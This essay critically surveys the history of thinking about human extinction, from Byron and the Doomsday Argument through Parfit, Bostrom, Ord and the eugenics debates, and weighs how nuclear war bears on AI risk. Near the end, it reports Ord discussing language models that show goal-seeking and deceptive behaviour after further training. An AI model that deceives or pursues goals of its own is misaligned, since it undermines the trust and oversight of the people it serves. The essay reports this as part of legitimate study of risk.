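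Moynihan mentions nuclear winter in his 2019 article for The Conversation, while discussing Lord Byron's poem "Darkness". In 1815 the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted, and by the next year a layer of sulphate particles had spread around the world, ruining harvests and causing famine. Storms in 1816 trapped Byron in a Swiss villa with Mary and Percy Shelley, and he wrote the poem, in which the sun goes out and the Earth freezes. Moynihan adds that "almost 150 years later" the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* used it to illustrate the severity of nuclear winter.

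This date cannot be right as it stands. A hundred and fifty years after 1816 is 1966, and nobody proposed nuclear winter until the 1980s. If the *Bulletin* printed the poem then, the gap was closer to 170 years. If it printed the poem in the 1960s, it must have been illustrating some other effect of nuclear war. The comparison is a good one, since Tambora's particles also cooled the ground by blocking sunlight. But until someone identifies the issue of the *Bulletin*, the reprint is poor evidence of a continuous tradition from the Romantics to the Cold War.

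### Whether nuclear war could cause extinction

Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In 2021 the US Congress asked for a new assessment, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major uncertainties at every stage, from the first fires to the effects on society. The uncertainties are largest at these two stages, because researchers know too little about how cities would burn and what smoke they would give off, and cannot predict well how people would respond. The report notes that uncertainty accumulates because each estimate depends on the one before it. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as "divided". The National Academies report also left out fallout, an omission that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called a major limitation in May 2026. A separate scientific panel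 is due to report to the United Nations in 2027.

Toon is among the more worried researchers. The abstract of his October 2026 lecture at Stanford, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), begins by noting that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range "from none to Earth's population". His own rough figures are:

| Cause of death | Possible scale |
|---|---|
| Fallout | About a tenth of the deaths from explosions |
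| Explosions in populated areas | Hundreds of millions |
| Failure of agriculture, through climate change and social breakdown | Up to ten times the deaths from explosions, approaching the whole population |

On these figures, fallout is the smallest of the three dangers, although it was the one that persuaded Russell that humanity might die out. Famine is the largest and the hardest to estimate. Toon says that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, for example, and that no US agency has set up a research programme to fill such gaps.

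Torres wrote in 2023 that the most recent studies suggest an all-out nuclear war would not cause extinction. Some experts are less sure. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* examined global health threats up to 2100 and judged that only two had "extinction potential", both at low probability: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI. The low probability could mean that such a war is unlikely or that some people would probably survive it, and only the second is relevant to Torres's claim.

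Even a war that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive. Some of them would live in places with fish, livestock or a milder climate, and they would adapt. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* discusses "resilient foods", which people could still produce when ordinary harvests fail, and argues that the long-term effects of a war depend crucially on such responses. On present evidence, a large nuclear war could kill billions of people but would probably not kill everyone, though no one can reliably estimate the chance that it would.

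### Torres's inference about AI

Torres points out that killing every person is hard because people live in Siberia, in the Amazon rainforest and on remote Pacific islands. Russell and Einstein had good reason to worry, given the science of their day, but their fear of total extinction turned out to be "overblown". Torres guesses that people who call artificial general intelligence an existential risk are making the same mistake, but admits that a thousand failed prophecies do not guarantee that the next one will fail.

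The argument deserves some weight. Russell said in 1954 that the best authorities were "unanimous", but most researchers would now think those authorities were too confident. Experts can agree that a new technology threatens everyone before they have worked out in detail how it would kill the last survivors. This is a reason to discount confident predictions of extinction from AI that lack such detail. It is also in tension with Moynihan's own lesson that people should not hastily dismiss the more outlandish AI scenarios.

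But the nuclear case is a poor guide to how hard extinction would be by other means. Remote communities might survive a nuclear war because soot and fallout aren't directed at survivors, and because nobody fighting the war would have much reason to bomb a small Pacific island. Someone who wanted to kill everyone could look for survivors or choose a weapon that spreads between people. The *Lancet* commission's category of malicious AI includes the use of AI to make new biological weapons. *Extinction of the human species* predicts that further breakthroughs will make more devastating weapons possible. These dangers may also prove to be exaggerated, but we can learn little about them from how far Siberia is from the nearest nuclear target.

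People who worry about AI generally don't rely on the claim that nuclear war is likely to kill everyone either. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* reproduces Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which are about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. These estimates cover permanent collapse as well as extinction. The people in Siberia and the Pacific might survive but be unable to rebuild, a possibility that Torres's argument does not address.

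## From Cold War thought to Bostrom, Ord and the research institutes

After the bomb, the next step in Moynihan's history is a question Enrico Fermi asked at Los Alamos in 1950. In his article for The Conversation, Moynihan describes Fermi and his colleagues walking to lunch and laughing about a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men steal New York's rubbish bins. Over lunch Fermi asked where everybody was, and the others understood that he was seriously asking about extraterrestrials. The galaxy is so large and old that, if technological civilisations often arose and survived, some should have had time to spread or become noticeable. Later searches for radio signals found nothing.

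If nobody else is out there, human extinction would remove something that the rest of the galaxy cannot replace. Moynihan also takes the galaxy's silence as a possible warning that civilisations like ours tend to destroy themselves. But these conclusions rest on different explanations of the silence. If intelligent life is rare because it hardly ever gets started, the silence is almost no evidence of how long civilisations last. The silence may also just mean that travel between stars is too hard. Moynihan's case is therefore stronger on what extinction would destroy than on how likely it is.

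Hear This Idea quotes a remark from *X-Risk* that connects this view of the universe directly to nuclear weapons. The anthropologist William Howells thought the chances of something like humans evolving twice were "not good, and we had better stay the hand that drops the bomb". Diderot had no reason to worry because he expected nature to produce humans again.

### The Doomsday Argument

In the mid-1980s the astrophysicist Brandon Carter found an argument that humanity will probably die out sooner than people think. The argument doesn't depend on any particular danger. Carter left it unpublished, but the philosopher John Leslie took it up.

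*A primer on the Doomsday argument* (Bostrom, 2001) introduces the reasoning with a hundred numbered cubicles. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a person appears in every cubicle, and if it lands tails, people appear only in the first ten. You find yourself in cubicle 7. If the coin landed tails, you were certain to be in the first ten cubicles, but if it landed heads, you had only a one in ten chance of being there. You should therefore raise your probability for tails from 50% to about 91%.

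Carter's argument treats your place in the order of human births like the number on the cubicle. Suppose that there are only two possibilities, and that they seem equally likely at first. Either humanity dies out soon, after 200 billion people have lived, or it survives and spreads, and 200 trillion people live in all. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, so your birth rank is near 100 billion. If you reason as though someone had picked you at random from everyone who will ever live, your chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second:

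(1 ÷ 200 billion) ÷ (1 ÷ 200 trillion) = 1,000

The smaller total is now 1,000 times more likely than the larger one, and its probability has risen from 50% to about 99.9%. The exact rank makes no difference as long as it is below 200 billion. Bostrom starts with only a 5% chance of early extinction, but the same calculation raises it to about 98%.

A standard objection is that your existence is itself evidence. According to the self-indication assumption, you should favour hypotheses on which more people exist, because they give you more chances to be one of them. *Doomsday Argument*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains that people who accept this assumption would not treat their birth rank as evidence against a large future population. In the example, the assumption makes the larger total 1,000 times likelier before you consider your rank, which exactly cancels the later shift towards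 the smaller total. Awkwardly, the assumption also gives people a strong reason to believe in enormous populations before they have looked for any.

Bostrom offers another response, which involves Fermi's question. If the universe contains many civilisations, and you count yourself as a random member of all of them, the shift in probability towards early extinction also disappears. This is harder to rely on because we have found no sign of other civilisations.

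Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, report that existential risk researchers widely accept reasoning of this kind, while outsiders are generally sceptical. Even if the argument fails, it helps explain how the field became so abstract. Carter's earlier work was on cosmology, and his argument applies equally to a species with no nuclear weapons.

### Schell, Sagan and Parfit

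Other writers began thinking about the long-term future because of nuclear war. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from the loss of all future generations. He thought extinction was worse than an enormous massacre because it would also deprive those later people of any chance to exist.

Carl Sagan, an astronomer who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, calculated that about 500 trillion more people could live if humanity survived on Earth for another 10 million years, according to Beard and Torres. That is roughly 100,000 times the number alive in the early 1980s.

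The British philosopher Derek Parfit turned the point into a comparison at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to consider three outcomes:

- peace;
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
- a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Nearly everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Killing the last 1% adds only about a hundredth as many deaths, but it also ends a history that could have continued far longer. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

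The comparison assumes that the survivors would eventually rebuild. If they could not, the war that killed 99% might destroy most of the future that extinction would. The comparison also assumes that preventing happy lives from beginning is a serious loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson disagreed, and Beard and Torres cite his view that utilitarians should want people to be happy but be "neutral about making happy people". On this view, Parfit cannot count the missing generations as a loss in their own right.

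In *Are we living at the hinge of history*, the philosopher MacAskill traces the idea that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" to Sagan, who he believes influenced Parfit. If he is right, there is a fairly direct line from nuclear winter research to the ethics that Bostrom and Ord later adopted. MacAskill's account is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between ideas.

But the moral argument is older than the bomb. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, for a utilitarian, failing to prevent human extinction would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Extinction was a remote question in ethical theory for Sidgwick, but by the time Parfit was writing, governments could cause it within a few hours.

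### Bostrom and the institutes

Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) contains the most detailed defence of the Doomsday Argument and examines possible causes of extinction. Bostrom also came to the subject through the Doomsday Argument, with a 1999 article in *Mind* called "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking". His early work on extinction therefore owed at least as much to probability theory as to nuclear strategy.

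Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, because earlier writers had mostly studied one danger at a time. Bostrom put them all into a single category and sorted the possible outcomes into four groups:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bang | A sudden disaster destroys intelligent life that originated on Earth |
| Crunch | Humanity survives but can never develop into something more advanced |
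| Shriek | An advanced "posthuman" civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises and gradually loses almost everything we value |

A nuclear war that killed everyone would be a bang, and one that left survivors permanently unable to recover would be a crunch. The other two categories come from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond the limits of human biology, and have little to do with Cold War fears.

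Bostrom also greatly raised the estimate of how many future lives were at stake. In a 2003 paper he supposed that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars, and that the region around each star could support about 10¹⁰ people. This gives 10²³ people per century. If survival guaranteed such a future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) lives for each century that it lasted. Many people find this a good reason to take tiny changes in the risk seriously, but others think it shows that the method is flawed, since supporters of almost any speculative project could claim that it has a tiny effect on an enormous number of lives.

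Bostrom established FHI at Oxford in 2005, and it operated until 2024. CSER followed at Cambridge in 2012. Its founders included Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and the cosmologist Martin Rees, who in *Our Final Century* (2003) gave civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the century. Money made in technology helped the field grow. The Los Angeles Review of Books reports that Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds, pledged more than $15 million to FHI.

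In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) place the field's "true foundation" much earlier, among scientists and philosophers working during and soon after the Second World War. Veterans of the Manhattan Project set up the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In 1957 Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could meet. Beard and Bronson credit these meetings with vital preparatory work for the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

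Moynihan's timeline leaves out all of this. It could have given him some of the evidence he needs that nuclear weapons made extinction a policy issue, although governments also had more ordinary reasons to sign these treaties, such as limiting fallout and the number of nuclear powers. Both histories give a large role to an organisation where one of the writers worked, so Beard and Bronson have an institutional interest too. Rachel Bronson headed the *Bulletin* when they wrote.

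### Nuclear war in Ord's estimates

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the bomb a prominent place in its chronology. He argues that humanity entered an unusually dangerous age on 16 July 1945, with the Trinity test, because its power to destroy itself had begun to outrun its wisdom. Hear This Idea lists his hundred-year estimates for other dangers alongside those for nuclear war and AI:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
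|---|---|
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord attributes nearly all the risk to human activity, which is one of the breaks with earlier thought that Moynihan emphasises. Ord ranks nuclear war as ten times as dangerous as all the natural risks combined, but only a hundredth as dangerous as AI. This ranking is compatible with his dating the danger from Trinity, because Trinity marks the start of a trend that other technologies have continued. Taken literally, the date is too early, since the few bombs that existed in 1945 could not have ended humanity.

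Ord returned to these figures in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He explained that he had not rated nuclear war higher partly because he knew of no scientific account of how existing arsenals could cause extinction, and no solid account of how they could permanently end civilisation. He thought the risk had increased since he made the estimates. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk had withdrawn.

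He called the picture for AI "mixed" because competition between companies had made matters worse, but governments had begun to pay attention. He was partly reassured that language models were not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals). That reassurance now looks weaker. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, he discusses models that show goal-seeking and even deceptive behaviour after further training.

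Ord gave no new probabilities in 2024. He had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and did not think any had moved very far. The numbers are his judgements, so they are better evidence of how one leading researcher ranks the dangers than of how large the dangers are.

### Haldane, Bernal, Stapledon and eugenics

Moynihan describes FHI and similar projects as "offshoots and continuations" of a task that people began in the Enlightenment, when they first saw themselves as responsible for humanity's future. For instance, he compares Bostrom's long-range planning with the French diplomat Benoît de Maillet's 1720s proposal to protect people from a changing climate with enormous engineering works.

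His closest forerunners date from between the world wars. Moynihan credits two British scientists, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal, with giving the first coherent account, in about 1930, of humanity's long-term potential and the dangers to it. They discussed settling space, rebuilding the human body and how civilisations fail. Haldane also warned that if civilisation collapsed, nothing guaranteed that survivors would build another. In 1937 the novelist Olaf Stapledon published *Star Maker*, which Moynihan calls a comparative study of omnicide.

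These writers wrote about much of Bostrom's subject matter before anyone had split a uranium atom. They probably also influenced him through transhumanism. *Cosmos-politanism*, a history of transhumanist ideas of world order since the First World War, quotes Stapledon and uses this tradition to explain current debates about existential risk.

Tyler Harper's essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books is also most damaging to Moynihan on this ancestry. Harper points out that the word "eugenics" never appears in *X-Risk*, although several of its heroes were eugenicists. In *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane imagines that growing embryos outside the womb has saved civilisation from the "greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Moynihan describes Haldane's programme as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley told the Eugenics Society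 that, without eugenics, "Humanity will gradually destroy itself".

Moynihan could answer that many eugenicists feared degeneration rather than extinction, a distinction his timeline already makes for the Victorians. This distinction would exclude some of Harper's examples, but not Huxley's warning, nor Haldane and Stapledon, whom Moynihan himself chose as forerunners. The omission makes the history look too much like a steady growth of moral responsibility, because some of the first people to plan for humanity's distant future also wanted to decide who should have children.

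The problem also matters for the modern definition, because anyone who wants to protect humanity's "potential" as well as its survival needs some view of which futures would fulfil it. Harper argues that present-day researchers should know this history when they make such judgements, though he accepts that their aims are laudable and doesn't accuse them of planning what the eugenicists planned.

Harper also hints that the book serves FHI's self-image, calling Moynihan's position as its informal historian "surely no accident". He offers little evidence beyond the omission and a shared optimism about technology. He also notes that Moynihan had mocked the space ambitions of Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos in *The Guardian*, and Musk was an FHI donor. Moynihan does not appear to have published a reply to the essay.

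Harper also disagrees with Moynihan about Darwin's effect. Moynihan thinks belief in slow change made people complacent about catastrophes. Harper argues that Darwin made extinction seem ordinary and gradual, so people could treat it as a long-term risk and plan against it. Both may be right, since someone who ignored comets could still worry about a slow biological decline. If so, the Victorian period contributed more to later thinking about risk than Moynihan allows.

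### One tradition or several

Beard and Torres describe the field since 2002 as three overlapping waves. Researchers in the first wanted to reach a transhumanist future and create as much well-being as possible. The second grew out of effective altruism, a movement that formed after 2009 and uses evidence and calculation to find the best ways to do good. Its members did not have to be transhumanists, but many adopted longtermism, and they brought the field far more money and people. In the third wave, researchers from subjects such as disaster studies and earth science focus less on single causes of catastrophe and more on how societies become vulnerable. For nuclear war, this means studying how the world would feed itself afterwards as well as how many warheads exist.

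Each wave continued after the next began, and many researchers have moved between them. Beard and Torres also find one strong continuity with the Cold War. Scientists who warned about nuclear winter traced a chain from war to fires, soot and famine, and Bostrom's generation likewise traced each danger from its cause to its effects.

People's goals changed more. Many of the nuclear scientists wanted governments or a world authority to restrict dangerous technology. The first transhumanists in the field feared several new technologies but thought humanity needed them to reach its potential, so they wanted to develop them safely. Both groups wanted to prevent extinction, but Moynihan's picture of a single Enlightenment project tends to hide this large difference between them.

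But Beard and Torres overstate the difference between Bostrom's concern for lost potential and an earlier focus on the process of dying and the loss of life. Schell, Sagan and Parfit had all treated the loss of future generations as central to the nuclear danger. Bostrom's larger innovation was to apply that concern to every possible cause of extinction, and to futures in which people survive but never achieve what they could have.

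Moynihan's own timeline leaves some room for several traditions. In the entry for the 1990s, he writes that the internet brought together "disparate communities" interested in transhumanism and the long-term future. Since these people had to find one another online, they had probably not all inherited the same project.
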